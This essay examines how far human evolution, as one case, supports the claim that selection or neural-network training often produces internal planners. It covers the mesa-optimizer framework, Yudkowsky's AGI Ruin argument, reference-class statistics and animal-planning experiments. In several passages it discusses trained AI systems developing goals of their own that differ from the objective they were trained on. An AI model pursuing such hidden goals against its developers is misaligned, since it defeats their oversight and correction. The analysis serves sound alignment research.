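# How much human evolution, as a single case, shows about whether selection produces inner optimizers

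## What human evolution is said to show about learned optimizers

In AI safety research, the evolution analogy compares training a neural network with human evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms that left more descendants, and it produced humans, who imagine future events, compare courses of action and pick one. Training also selects, in a sense. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, repeatedly adjusts a network's numerical parameters to reduce its error on some task. People who use the analogy infer that training may likewise produce systems that plan, perhaps toward goals of their own. The difficulty with this inference is that it rests on a single case.

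### Optimizers that produce optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied most of the vocabulary for this comparison. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score well on an objective that the system itself represents. Planning algorithms, which search through possible plans, are optimizers, and so is gradient descent, which searches through parameter settings. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on what happens inside it, so two systems could behave identically even though only one is an optimizer.

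An optimizer that selects among systems sometimes selects one that is itself an optimizer. The outer process is then the base optimizer, and the selected system is an inner optimizer, or "mesa-optimizer", the paper's term. The base optimizer selects systems by their performance on the base objective, while the inner optimizer chooses its outputs by its own objective, which nobody wrote down and which only correlated with good performance during selection. An internal planner is an inner optimizer that searches over possible courses of action.

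Hubinger and colleagues use biology to illustrate that many selected systems are not inner optimizers. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an organism spreads its genes, counting the copies its relatives carry. Most organisms, such as plants, aren't trying to achieve anything. They carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Humans have heuristics too, but their brains also run goal-directed search, which lets them do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers. They don't search for fitness, though. Few people care how common their gene variants are in the population, and some decide to have no children.

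In a footnote, the same authors say they do not expect this example to "live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". An existence proof shows that something can happen, but not how often it does.

### Three claims that share one example

Other writers have relied more heavily on the example. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin" (2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence would kill everyone. One is that even intensive training on an exact criterion does not give a system the aim of satisfying that criterion. Yudkowsky writes that this is what happened in "the only case we know about", human evolution. He also calls human evolution "our one data point actually featuring the phenomenon in question", and advises suspicion of anyone who sets it aside in favour of cases where no general intelligence emerged.

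In Zack M. Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a pessimist character named Doomimir makes the same point. He presents human evolution as empirical evidence that current approaches to AI will fail, and says he keeps returning to it because it is "our only example of an outer optimization loop producing an inner general intelligence". His opponent Simplicia had hoped for evidence about AI, and complains that she has been hearing this analogy to an unrelated field for fifteen years.

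The example still appears in Hanada's *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a set of university lecture notes. Hanada explains that a trained model may do better by searching for good answers than by memorizing them, and adds that "a famous example is ourselves". According to Hanada, evolution optimized humans for leaving offspring, but humans pursue pleasure, love and curiosity.

These passages mix three claims that need different evidence:

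- The possibility claim: selection can produce internal planners.
- The frequency claim: selection for general competence, meaning selection that rewards success across many varied tasks or environments, often produces them.
- The mismatch claim: the planners' goals differ from the criterion that selected them.

The question here is the frequency claim, but most of the writers quoted are arguing for other claims. Hubinger and colleagues make the possibility claim in their footnote and the mismatch claim in their remark about childlessness. Yudkowsky and Doomimir both argue for mismatch and take possibility for granted. Hanada uses the example for both. Even the dissent is mostly about mismatch. Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), reads the same history as a success for evolution, because humans have outdone a typical great ape species more than ten-thousandfold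 in replicating their genes. If Cannell is right, the mismatch claim loses support, but humans still plan, and the frequency claim is no more or less supported than before.

To estimate how often inner optimizers pursue the wrong goal, one would collect cases in which selection produced an inner optimizer and check their goals. Human evolution is a sample of one for that question. Estimating how often selection produces inner optimizers at all also requires the cases in which it failed to. A collection that admits only cases "featuring the phenomenon" has a success rate of 100 percent by construction. Doomimir's "only example" gives the number of successes, which is one, but not the number of attempts. Doomimir was arguing about something else, but a reader who wants to use the phrase to support the frequency claim would need both numbers.

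### Arguments that planners should be common

Some of the same authors do defend the frequency claim, or something near it, and they don't do it from the human case alone.

Hubinger and colleagues start from the observation that tasks differ in how much they reward search. Simple rules suffice for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a base optimizer gains nothing there by producing a searcher. Human survival in the savanna, they write, "did seem to benefit". Their explanation is variety, and they sketch it in a toy model. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which demands a completely different response. The base optimizer has a total of P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. It can spend them on ready-made responses, or on building a system that performs x bits of search for itself whenever it meets a situation, at a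 construction cost of f(x). Whatever remains after construction has to stretch over all N situations, but the system's own search applies in full to each one. The best amount of built-in search is then

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right).$$

For illustration, suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 50 bits to build. With 10 kinds of situation, an extra bit of search removes 5 bits of tuning from each kind and adds back only 1, so pure heuristics do better. With 100 kinds, it removes half a bit from each for the same gain, so search does better. The gain and loss are equal at 50 kinds.

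The argument uses evolution as an illustration. Plants rely on simple policies because evolution spreads its tuning over a great range of circumstances. Animals with nervous systems can work some things out on the spot, and humans do this well enough to outperform other species in novel environments. The illustration fits the model but can hardly test it, since the human outcome was known before the model was written. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes questionable simplifying assumptions, and they raise a separate obstacle, which they call reachability. A base optimizer that moves in small improving steps may never arrive at a searcher, however good the finished searcher would be, if half-built searchers perform badly. This matters a good deal for the frequency claim, because the model covers when search would improve performance, while the rate at which selection produces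 searchers also depends on how often it can reach them.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more direct defence in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* they write that the emergence of humans with many desires that they doggedly pursue "wasn't a fluke", because people who kept steering toward a sharper axe or a better ally tended to get one. On another page, *The Road to Wanting*, they ask why natural selection produces wanting "over and over", and look to other animals for the answer. Brains use energy, so if flexible behaviour had helped only at the human level, they argue, the mouse's brain would have stayed the size of a spider's. Small amounts of imagination and planning must therefore have been worth the energy in many animals long before humans appeared.

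This is the right sort of argument for the frequency claim, because it would replace one success with many. But it counts cases of "wantlike" behaviour, a category that for Yudkowsky and Soares begins with the thermostat, which they grant neither predicts consequences nor searches through actions. Beavers come much closer to planning in their account, though they label that part speculation. A third page, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, describes squirrels that hoard nuts by instinct, because evolution could stumble on that instinct far more easily than it could build a squirrel that stores food as part of a long-term plan. The supplement's examples are therefore compatible with wanting being everywhere in the animal kingdom and internal planners being fairly rare.

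### Reading a rate from one observation

Using one instance to estimate how often something happens is an ordinary problem in probability. For example, someone might draw a coin from a bag, toss it once, see heads, and then try to estimate how often that coin lands heads.

The unknown rate θ is the probability that a toss of this coin gives heads. For evolution, a trial is one case of selection for general competence, a success is a trial that produces an internal planner, and θ is the probability of success.

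The likelihood of a particular θ is the probability of the observed result if that θ were the true one. Hanada introduces the idea with 17 heads in 20 tosses, for which the likelihood is 1140θ¹⁷(1 − θ)³. It peaks at θ = 0.85, where it is about 0.243; for a fair coin it is about 0.001. The twenty tosses therefore favour a rate of 0.85 over a fair coin by a factor of more than 200. After a single head, the likelihood is just θ, so the factor is only 1.7. The value with the highest likelihood is then θ = 1, a coin that never lands tails, which hardly anyone would conclude from one toss.

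What holds people back is the prior, the probability they gave to each value of θ before the toss. Suppose the bag holds equal numbers of three kinds of coin, with rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Each kind starts at one third. Multiplying each third by its likelihood, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, the probabilities after the toss: about 7 percent for the 0.1 coin, 33 percent for the fair one and 60 percent for the 0.9 coin. The chance of heads on the next toss has gone from 50 percent to 71 percent. (Laplace's rule of succession does the same calculation for a prior that spreads its probability evenly over every θ from 0 to 1.)

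If eight of every ten coins in the bag instead have a rate of 0.1, one has a rate of 0.5 and one has a rate of 0.9, the chance of heads is 22 percent before the first toss and 52 percent after one head. In both versions, one head raises the estimate a lot, but the resulting estimate depends heavily on the mix of coins in the bag. For evolution, nobody has observed the corresponding mix of rates at which selection produces inner optimizers.

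One conclusion holds for any bag. The coin cannot be one that never lands heads, because θ = 0 has a likelihood of zero once a head has come up. That is the existence proof in the language of probability, and it is all that the possibility claim needs. The frequency claim needs a good deal more, and before human evolution yields any number for θ, somebody has to choose:

1. What counts as a success. Humans do, on nearly any definition, but beavers and wasps are open to argument, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists.
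2. What counts as a trial. The candidates include every lineage that natural selection has acted on, every lineage with a nervous system, and only those that faced highly varied environments. The narrower the reference class, as statisticians call the set of cases from which humans are treated as a draw, the fewer failures it is likely to contain.
3. How many of the cases are independent. Ten related species that plan may owe it all to one ancestor.
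4. Whether humans are a fair draw from the class. It takes a planner to ask the question, so whoever asks it was bound to find at least one success, their own lineage, even if θ is tiny.
5. Which prior to put on θ, or, for someone who would rather compare rival hypotheses than estimate a rate, which hypotheses to compare and how probable each one makes the human case.
6. How far a rate for natural selection carries over to gradient descent, given how differently the two work. This can itself be a probability, r, that both processes share the same θ. Someone who sets r at zero can accept any estimate for evolution and learn nothing from it about networks.

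## Deciding which animals count as internal planners

Anyone who wants to count how often selection has produced an internal planner needs a way to recognise one. Almost every animal meets a loose standard and only humans clearly meet a strict one, so two people who agree about every experiment can still count very different numbers of successes. Three standards cover most of what people have in mind:

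- The learning threshold: the animal changes its behaviour in the light of results, or carries out some other kind of search during its life.
- The planning threshold: the animal prepares for a future need by representing several courses of action and comparing where they lead.
- The open-ended threshold: the animal can plan for almost any goal, in domains for which neither evolution nor training prepared it, as people do when they organise a wedding or a pension.

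Most animals reach the learning threshold. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, notes that most vertebrates and invertebrates are capable of both Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal takes on the value of whatever follows it, and instrumental conditioning, in which a rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Since Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers, an animal that learns could count as an inner optimizer, with food and pain supplying the objective. But it need not be an internal planner, because it searches over habits through many rounds of trial and error, rather than over courses of action it might take next.

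The frequency claim about AI requires counting the animals that meet the planning threshold. Internal planners worry people because they could work out a route to their goal that was never rewarded in training, whereas learning from reward alone mostly repeats behavior that has already been rewarded. The claim doesn't require human breadth, since a system that planned only about software would still be an internal planner. Yudkowsky and Doomimir, however, both talk about general intelligence, which belongs with the open-ended threshold, and only humans meet that one. Either threshold is legitimate as long as the count and the conclusion both use it, so a long list of species that learn doesn't show that planners are common.

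### Habits that look like plans

Whether an animal meets the planning threshold depends on what happens inside it, but experimenters mostly see only its behavior. Ants, for example, remove any nestmate that smells of oleic acid, a chemical that corpses give off. When the nestmate is dead, this looks like forethought about hygiene, but ants also remove live nestmates that smell of the acid. Corda and Zapata (2026), in *El futuro como tarea* ("The Future as a Task"), use this case to illustrate a rigid mechanism, which a single test with a live, acid-scented ant can reveal. Learned habits are harder to distinguish from plans because they adjust to circumstances.

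The usual experiment comes from a proposal by the psychologist Endel Tulving. In an Estonian children's story, a girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the cake because she has no spoon, and the next night she goes to bed holding one. An animal passes the "spoon test" if it has met a problem in one place, picks up the right tool somewhere else, and keeps it for later. Thomas Suddendorf and colleagues, long sceptical of animal foresight, wanted stronger evidence, which according to Corda and Zapata meant success on a single trial, with a novel problem, away from the place where the problem occurs, and in more than one domain.

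### Ravens that save tools and tokens

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tried to meet several of these demands. Ravens and other corvids habitually hide food, so a raven that stores food for tomorrow may only be following a specialised instinct. The researchers therefore tested five hand-raised ravens on using tools and bartering with people, neither of which ravens do naturally.

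In the tool task, a raven had five trials to learn that a certain stone released food from an apparatus. It also handled objects that didn't work. The next day, the experimenters showed it the loaded apparatus with no stone available, then took the apparatus away. An hour later, in a different place, they offered the bird a tray with the stone and three useless objects. They brought the apparatus back 15 minutes after the bird chose. The bartering task was much the same, except that the birds first had 35 trials of swapping a bottle-cap token for food.

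The ravens picked the token 143 times out of 144, and they chose the stone and used it successfully in an average of 11 of 14 trials. With an overnight delay of 17 hours, success averaged 89 percent with the stone and 96 percent with the token. The experimenters then added to the tray a small piece of food that a bird could eat at once. Ravens always took this food when the tray held no tool or token, but they passed it up for the stone or the token in about 74 percent of trials. When the experimenters removed the delay, that figure rose to 100 percent.

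Kabadayi and Osvath emphasized two of these results. First, the ravens chose correctly in all eight first trials (some birds did both tasks), before any bird had experienced the delay in that task. Random guessing among four objects would produce eight correct choices about once in 65,000 attempts. Second, the ravens chose the stone or token more often when the better food was closer in time, which suggests that they weren't just attached to the object. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan across domains about as well as apes do.

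But ruling out guesswork doesn't rule out learning, because the training had already made the stone and the token valuable to the ravens. Lind tested this explanation by simulating 500 animals that could not imagine the future and putting them through roughly the same training and tests as the ravens. Lind also simulated an earlier tool-saving study of orangutans and bonobos by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call.

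Each simulated animal has two kinds of memory. One, *v*, records how worthwhile a behaviour B has been in response to a stimulus S. The other, *w*, records how good it has been to encounter S at all. When behaviour B in the presence of S leads to a new stimulus S′, both memories move part of the way toward the value of S′:

$$\Delta v_{S\to B}=\alpha\,(u_{S'}+w_{S'}-v_{S\to B}),\qquad \Delta w_S=\alpha\,(u_{S'}+w_{S'}-w_S).$$

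Here *u* is the inborn value of a stimulus, which Lind set at 6 for the good food and 2 for the small piece. The speed of learning, α, is 0.2. The animal then chooses each behaviour with a probability proportional to e^*v*, so its odds rise steeply with *v*.

Suppose every *w* starts at zero. The first time the stone produces food, the apparatus gains a value of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The next time the animal picks up the stone and reaches the apparatus, the stone gains 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. Value spreads backwards one step at a time until the inedible stone is worth nearly as much as the food it leads to. If taking the stone then has a stored value of 6 and taking the small piece of food has a value of 2, the animal chooses the stone about 98 percent of the time. The animal only compares two values learned from past trials, even though its choice looks like self-control in the service of a plan.

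The simulated animals reproduced most of the pattern. They preferred the useful objects, and the simulated ravens outdid the simulated apes, as in the real studies. The ravens did better because they had more training and had also learned that the other objects were worthless. When Lind removed the *w* memory, the animals failed and took the small piece of food instead. In answer to the evidence about delay, Lind argues that a learner should also improve without the delay, because picking up the useful object could then lead to food every time and at once, rather than only every second time.

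The simulated ravens didn't always match the real ones. They did worse in the tool task, perhaps because the real birds had years of experience with people and objects. In the token task, the simulated ravens almost never took the small piece of food, whereas real ravens took it in about a quarter of trials. This difference is hard to interpret because nobody measured how strongly the ravens preferred one food to the other. The simulations therefore show only that learning could have produced the real ravens' choices.

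The dispute also shows a weakness in the usual definition of planning. In a reply to earlier critics, Osvath and Kabadayi had defined flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope" in domains where the animal has no predisposition. Lind's simulated animals meet this definition, although they cannot simulate any outcomes. They would fail the planning threshold, which requires an animal to compare possible futures and not just behave in ways that suit them.

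### Making every tool valuable

In a stricter test, the animal chooses among several tools that have all brought rewards before, so it can't identify the right one from past reward alone. Even children find this hard. Corda and Zapata describe an experiment in which children learned to work two sticker machines with differently coloured tokens. The experimenters took one machine away and later let each child choose a token for the machine that remained. Only 15 of the 55 three- and four-year-olds chose correctly, compared with 39 of the 61 five-year-olds.

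In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) ran a test of this kind on another corvid. The team included researchers who had published opposing interpretations of animal planning, and it preregistered the design. A crow saw one apparatus loaded with meat. Five minutes later, in the next compartment, it chose among a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a piece of apple, and ten minutes after that it could return to the apparatus. The stick had been the useful tool while the crows were learning this routine. In the test they needed the stone on some trials and the hook on others, so a crow that chose by past reward should have kept taking the stick.

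Four of the nine crows reached the test. Three of them chose correctly in 9, 7 and 7 trials out of 10, where guessing would give 2, and the fourth in 3. This is better evidence than the raven study provides, though it comes from very few birds, and Boeckle and colleagues say they can't completely exclude associative learning. The crows may have learned to pair each apparatus with its tool, and remembering the apparatus might then have made the matching tool attractive, without any thought of what would happen ten minutes later. As a control, Boeckle and colleagues propose destroying the apparatus in front of the crow and checking whether it still takes the tool.

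Recent reviews differ over how strong this evidence is. Corda and Zapata conclude that at least some New Caledonian crows represent the future. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, counts scrub jays, apes and ravens as planning for needs they don't yet feel, but does not address Lind's simulations. Attempts at replication have been less encouraging. Scrub jays stored food in places where they had learned to expect no breakfast, but *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review, reports that the result did not replicate in Canada jays. Another review, *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, reports that squirrel monkeys passed a test of planning for future needs that rats and rhesus macaques appeared to fail.

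An earlier study had found great apes surprisingly poor at keeping a token to exchange for food later, but in a replication, *Great apes can defer exchange*, chimpanzees and orangutans succeeded. The experimenters acknowledged that after so much training, the apes might have picked the token only because it had often brought a reward. Replications can change which species pass these tests, but they rarely show how the animals pass them.

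### Possible routes in the rat brain

Brain recordings show the mechanism more directly. The hippocampus, a region central to memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. While a rat runs, these cells also fire in sequences, several times a second, that trace a path ahead of the rat's position. Neuroscientists call these sequences theta sweeps, after the brain rhythm that paces them. They can work out from the firing which places a sweep passes through.

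As a rat approaches the fork in a T-shaped maze, sweeps of hippocampal activity extend toward the left and right arms in turn. *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* (Nakano, Barry and Clopath, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the rat is planning by trying out each option. The original experiment found that the sweeps did not predict which way the rat would turn. The medial entorhinal cortex, a major source of input to the hippocampus, produces sweeps that alternate between left and right anyway. In a simulation, Nakano and colleagues sent such sweeps out at a fixed angle, regardless of the maze walls. The standard decoding method, which can output only places the rat has visited, made them look like trips down each arm.

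Nakano and colleagues then examined recordings from a real rat. Its hippocampal sweeps alternated at the fork, but they also alternated on the return journey, where the correct turn was always the same, and at corners where the rat could go only one way. Entorhinal activity preceded hippocampal activity by roughly 35 milliseconds. These data came from a single animal, so the pattern may be less general than it looks. They also cite an experiment in which disrupting a region that helps drive the theta rhythm impaired performance only when the disruption came during the return journey, not during the approach to the choice.

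Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, found that the paths decoded from rats' sweeps tended to point toward a goal, whichever way the rat was facing or moving. A fixed left-right rhythm doesn't explain this. The five rats had learned to cross a maze of 61 hexagonal platforms to an unmarked goal. At each step, a rat waited on its platform for about ten seconds until two neighbouring platforms rose, and then had to pick one. This often meant facing or moving away from the goal. Across 137,651 sweeps, the tendency to point toward the goal was stronger before correct choices than before mistakes, though the difference was modest and rests on only five animals.

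This is a correlation, and Yu and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test what happens when the sweeps are disrupted. The recordings before each choice also come from the waiting period, when the rat didn't yet know which two platforms would rise, so it can't have been using the sweeps to compare them. A remembered goal direction is useful for planning, but the rat could also just take whichever platform lies closer to that direction. Only the T-maze sweeps look like a comparison of options, and they may have nothing to do with the choice. A convincing case would need sweeps that both look like a comparison and are related to the choice in the same recording, along with evidence that disrupting them changes what the rat chooses.

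### How the animal groups compare

Humans can also plan for several possible futures at once. To test for this, experimenters drop a reward into a tube that forks into two exits, so that an animal can be sure of catching it only by covering both. Four-year-old children do so from the first trial, but two-year-olds rarely do. Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025), in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, gave the test to 12 elephants. One, Nammei, began to cover both exits with her trunk after 205 trials, and did so in 89 of her next 192 solo trials. The other eleven never did so consistently. Their failure is only weak evidence that they can't plan this way, because covering two holes with one trunk is awkward and half the apple pieces may be good enough for an elephant. Hope and colleagues also review mixed results from apes, including unpublished data in which 4 of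 21 chimpanzees covered both exits on the first trial.

Other studies find parts of the human ability in animals. According to the review *Why might animals remember?*, New Caledonian crows have completed three-step tasks in which they needed one tool to get another, and great apes have completed up to five steps. Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects* (2026) discusses experiments in which a bonobo played along with pretence. If it could distinguish an imaginary object from the real situation, it may have one of the abilities needed to imagine a future. Such abilities can be uneven. Literary Hub's *Instinct vs. Insight* describes two dolphins that had to drop a weight into an apparatus and then use a stick before a door shut. They kept dropping the weight before racing off for the stick, and eventually gave up, although fetching the stick first would have solved the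 problem.

None of this comes close to open-ended planning. Even the ravens' two domains were ones experimenters had trained them in. The table therefore gives only humans a "yes" at that threshold. A "no" means that good evidence is lacking, which for some animals may only be because they have rarely been tested. The cuttlefish entry has the thinnest support. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, a 2026 paper on another subject, mentions research on their future-oriented foraging and ability to wait for better food. At the planning threshold, which is the one that matters for the frequency claim, only humans pass without dispute, and seven other groups are disputed.

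| Group | Learning | Planning for a future need | Open-ended planning | Main evidence on planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Plans in almost every domain |
| Other great apes | Yes | Disputed | No | Save tools and tokens; training may explain it |
| Monkeys | Yes | Disputed | No | Squirrel monkeys passed a test that rhesus macaques appeared to fail |
| Rats | Yes | Disputed | No | Sweeps toward the goal; role in choice unproven |
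| Elephants | Yes | Disputed | No | Anecdotes; one of 12 often covered both exits |
| Dolphins | Yes | Disputed | No | Some preparation, with persistent errors |
| Corvids | Yes | Disputed | No | Ravens and crows choose tools for later use; learning not excluded |
| Cuttlefish | Yes | Disputed | No | Future-oriented foraging |
| Most other animals | Yes | No | No | Conditioning is widespread |
| Plants | No | No | No | Heuristics that evolution selected in advance |

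## Choosing the set of cases that humans are drawn from

A list of the animals that may plan tells us the number of successes, but to calculate a rate, we also need the number of trials. Humans are one success out of 17 if we count only the species on the human branch of the ape family as trials, and one out of perhaps 50 billion if we count every species that has ever lived.

### Narrowing the class until one case is left

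Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such classes the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class (Hájek 2007). Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons is to reach 80. The records for all 60-year-olds give one frequency, those for smokers a lower one and those for marathon runners a higher one. All three can be accurate, and nothing in the records shows which one applies to her. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that the problem affects almost every account of what probabilities are. Someone who thinks of a probability as a degree of belief, for example, still has to decide which frequency should guide that belief.

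The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. An insurer would narrow the class from 60-year-olds to 60-year-old smokers, then to those who also run, and stop before too few people remained to give a stable frequency. Each step makes the class more like the person being insured but leaves fewer records to estimate from. This works tolerably well for insurers because they have records of so many people that they can narrow the class a fair amount and still get fairly steady numbers.

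Reichenbach's rule soon stops helping with human evolution. The class that resembles humans in every relevant respect contains only humans, and its success rate of 100 percent comes from one case, which is too few for a reliable statistic. The class therefore has to be wider, and it could be widened to close relatives, to animals with similar brains, or to animals that faced similar environments. These classes overlap, but none contains another. A crow has a large brain for its size but is a very distant relative, while *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. Reichenbach's rule favours a class over a broader one that contains it, but it doesn't rank classes that merely overlap.

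*Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a 2025 paper about statistics and machine learning, argues that the problem becomes milder for someone who makes a great many predictions at once, as insurers do. The same statistical tools can't settle the probability for a single case such as human evolution, so more data wouldn't help here.

### Hominins, large brains and all of life

The strict count of successes below includes only open-ended planners. The loose count includes every animal with some evidence of planning for a future need, even where learning could explain the behaviour.

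Hominins are humans and the extinct species on our side of the split from chimpanzees. *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024) estimates dates for 17 hominin species: seven of *Homo*, seven of *Australopithecus* and three of *Paranthropus*, a group of heavy-jawed relatives. According to Live Science's *How many early human species existed on Earth?*, the Smithsonian's natural history museum lists at least 21, not including the Denisovans.

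On the strict count, one hominin species is a success, and Neanderthals may be a second. Mussini (2023) notes in *Children of time* that both species had brains larger than 1,400 cubic centimetres, and that Neanderthals used fire, built tools from several parts and made ornaments. Mussini considers it unknown whether they could have developed a technological civilization, though that is a stricter test than open-ended planning. The loose count could be as high as 17 out of 17. If the other great apes plan, the simplest assumption is that the ancestor they share with us planned too, and that every hominin inherited the ability.

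Hominins are an attractive class because they differ from humans in relatively few ways. But if they all inherited planning, the class can show only how often planners become open-ended planners. The frequency claim is about trials that began without a planner, and this class contains no such trials.

One hominin's success may also have cut short the trials of others. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) suggests that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among the hominins, and that humans then took over the niche and drove the others extinct. Whether this happened to the Neanderthals is debated. Van Holstein and Foley found signs that new hominin species appeared less often when many already existed, as they would if they were competing for a limited number of niches. Within *Homo*, new species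 seemed to appear more often when many already existed. Either pattern means that hominin species were not independent trials, and a species that died out because of humans is better described as an interrupted trial than as a failed one.

The class of large-brained animals contains more separate evolutionary histories. Biologists often compare brains by encephalization quotient (EQ), an animal's brain mass divided by the typical brain mass for its body size. Mussini maps high EQs and related traits such as tool use and culture across eight lineages: Old World monkeys and apes, New World monkeys, whales and dolphins, elephants and their relatives, parrots, corvids, squid and cuttlefish, and octopuses. One of the eight contains open-ended planners. On the loose count, seven are successes, because every lineage except parrots includes at least one species with some evidence of planning. For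 octopuses, the evidence is a species that builds shelters and carries them around, possibly for later use. Parrots could be an eighth success, but Mussini's best example is a cockatoo that makes several tools and uses them in sequence, which need not involve preparing for the future.

The rate of seven out of eight is high partly because of how the animals got onto the list. EQ doesn't apply to octopuses or cuttlefish, so they qualify through their complex nervous systems and clever behaviour. Rats don't qualify, even though recordings from their brains are some of the most direct evidence about how an animal might plan. If researchers assemble a class by looking for clever animals, it will have a high success rate however evolution usually works. The count of eight also depends on how finely Mussini divides the groups. He reports that high intelligence almost certainly evolved at least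 three times among Old World monkeys and apes, in baboons, macaques and apes, so a finer division would turn that one case into three.

The widest class is every species that has ever lived. In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (Mayr and Sagan, 1996), Mayr puts the total at perhaps 50 billion, while Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, puts it at about 100 million, 500 times fewer. Mayr admits his figure is speculative. He starts from 30 million living species that last 100,000 years on average. This implies 300 new species a year, and at that rate 50 billion species would arise in only about 170 million years, so the total depends heavily on how diverse life was in the distant past.

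Nobody has counted the planners in this class, but they must be a tiny minority on any plausible view. Mills and colleagues put the number of mammal species at about 7,000. If every one of them could plan, they would still make up only about one in 4,300 of Mayr's living species, and adding every bird wouldn't bring the share close to one in a thousand. This class includes all the failures, so using it avoids the charge of picking only favorable cases. But most of its members probably weren't trials of the right kind. Selection on a moss, for example, may never have rewarded success across many varied tasks, in which case the moss shouldn't count as a failed planner.

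| Class | Cases | Strict successes | Loose successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hominins | 17 species (van Holstein and Foley); at least 21 (Smithsonian list, via Live Science) | 1, or 2 with Neanderthals | Possibly all |
| Large-brained animals | 8 lineages (Mussini) | 1 | 7, or 8 with parrots |
| All lineages | About 100 million species (Lineweaver) to 50 billion (Mayr) | 1, or 2 with Neanderthals | Unknown; under 1 in 1,000 living species |

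The strict column hardly changes because it counts the same success in every row. The loose column is an upper limit. If the ravens, elephants and cuttlefish turn out to rely on learned values, its seven out of eight falls to one out of eight.

### One success in 50 billion species, or one in one planet

Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, and Sagan, an astronomer, disagreed about this choice in 1995, when they debated whether it was worth searching for radio signals from other civilizations. Both thought that life was probably common in the universe, but they disagreed about how often it leads to intelligence.

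Mayr answered by counting the lineages that had not produced intelligence. Bacteria and their relatives split into 50 to 100 lineages and were the only life on Earth for two billion years without producing it. Millions of species of plants and fungi did not produce it either. Of the 60 to 80 major lineages of animals, only the one that includes vertebrates led to what he calls genuine intelligence, and within the mammals only one of about 24 orders led to high intelligence. He believed in the "utter improbability" of high intelligence because it had arisen only once among perhaps 50 billion species.

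Sagan objected that Mayr was drawing a general conclusion from one planet and "cannot have it both ways". If that was legitimate, Sagan argued, the obvious unit to count was the planet, and the only one we know has produced a technological species with about five billion years still to go, so other Earth-like planets should do the same. If it wasn't legitimate, Mayr's one-in-50-billion argument failed too.

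The two counts are in fact compatible, because they give the probabilities of different things. Suppose that each of N species has the same small chance p of becoming intelligent, independently of the others. The chance that a planet produces at least one intelligent species is then

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If N is 50 billion and p is one in 50 billion, the chance that at least one species becomes intelligent is about 63 percent. This figure is only an illustration, since real species don't have equal or independent chances. Mayr's rate makes intelligence very unlikely for a species picked at random, but someone could accept that rate and still expect most planets like Earth to produce intelligence. Sagan's count has a different flaw, which is that the debate could only take place on a planet where some species had become intelligent.

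When Mayr complained that bacteria and single-celled organisms had never evolved "smartness", Sagan replied that they had, because they are our ancestors. Lineweaver later took Mayr's side, pointing out that Mayr meant the lineages that split off from ours and stayed unintelligent, in the case of bacteria for some three billion years. Lineweaver is surely right about what Mayr meant, but Sagan's reply still reveals a mistake in the total of 50 billion. Many species lie on the line of descent from early bacteria to humans, and Mayr counted all of them except the last as failures, when they were earlier stages of the one trial that succeeded. The same applies to the 17 hominins, some of which were probably our ancestors.

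By the end, Mayr himself described most of the probabilities in the debate as "extrapolated from a sample of one".

### Whether other lineages were heading the same way

Evolution is convergent when separate lineages evolve the same trait, as insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats did with flight. If many lineages have converged on a trait, it can't be very hard for selection to produce. Frank Drake, the astronomer who ran the first radio search for extraterrestrial civilizations, applied this reasoning to intelligence. He told Lineweaver that brains had grown steadily throughout the fossil record, in all varieties of animals.

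Lineweaver argues that the trend mostly reflects humans' choice of which trait to graph. Humans have the highest EQ, so they chose to study EQ, traced it back through their own ancestors, and found that it had risen. Doing the same with any extreme trait would give the same picture. He sketches a graph of the "nasalization quotient", the length of an animal's nose relative to its body, which climbs steadily toward the elephant. An elephant that drew this graph could conclude that evolution favours long noses. Yet most of the lineages that split off from the elephant's ancestors kept their noses much as they were, and in Lineweaver's reading most of those that split off from ours kept the same relative brain size. He gives little weight to exceptions such as dolphins, which have had large brains for about 20 million years but have not built a radio telescope.

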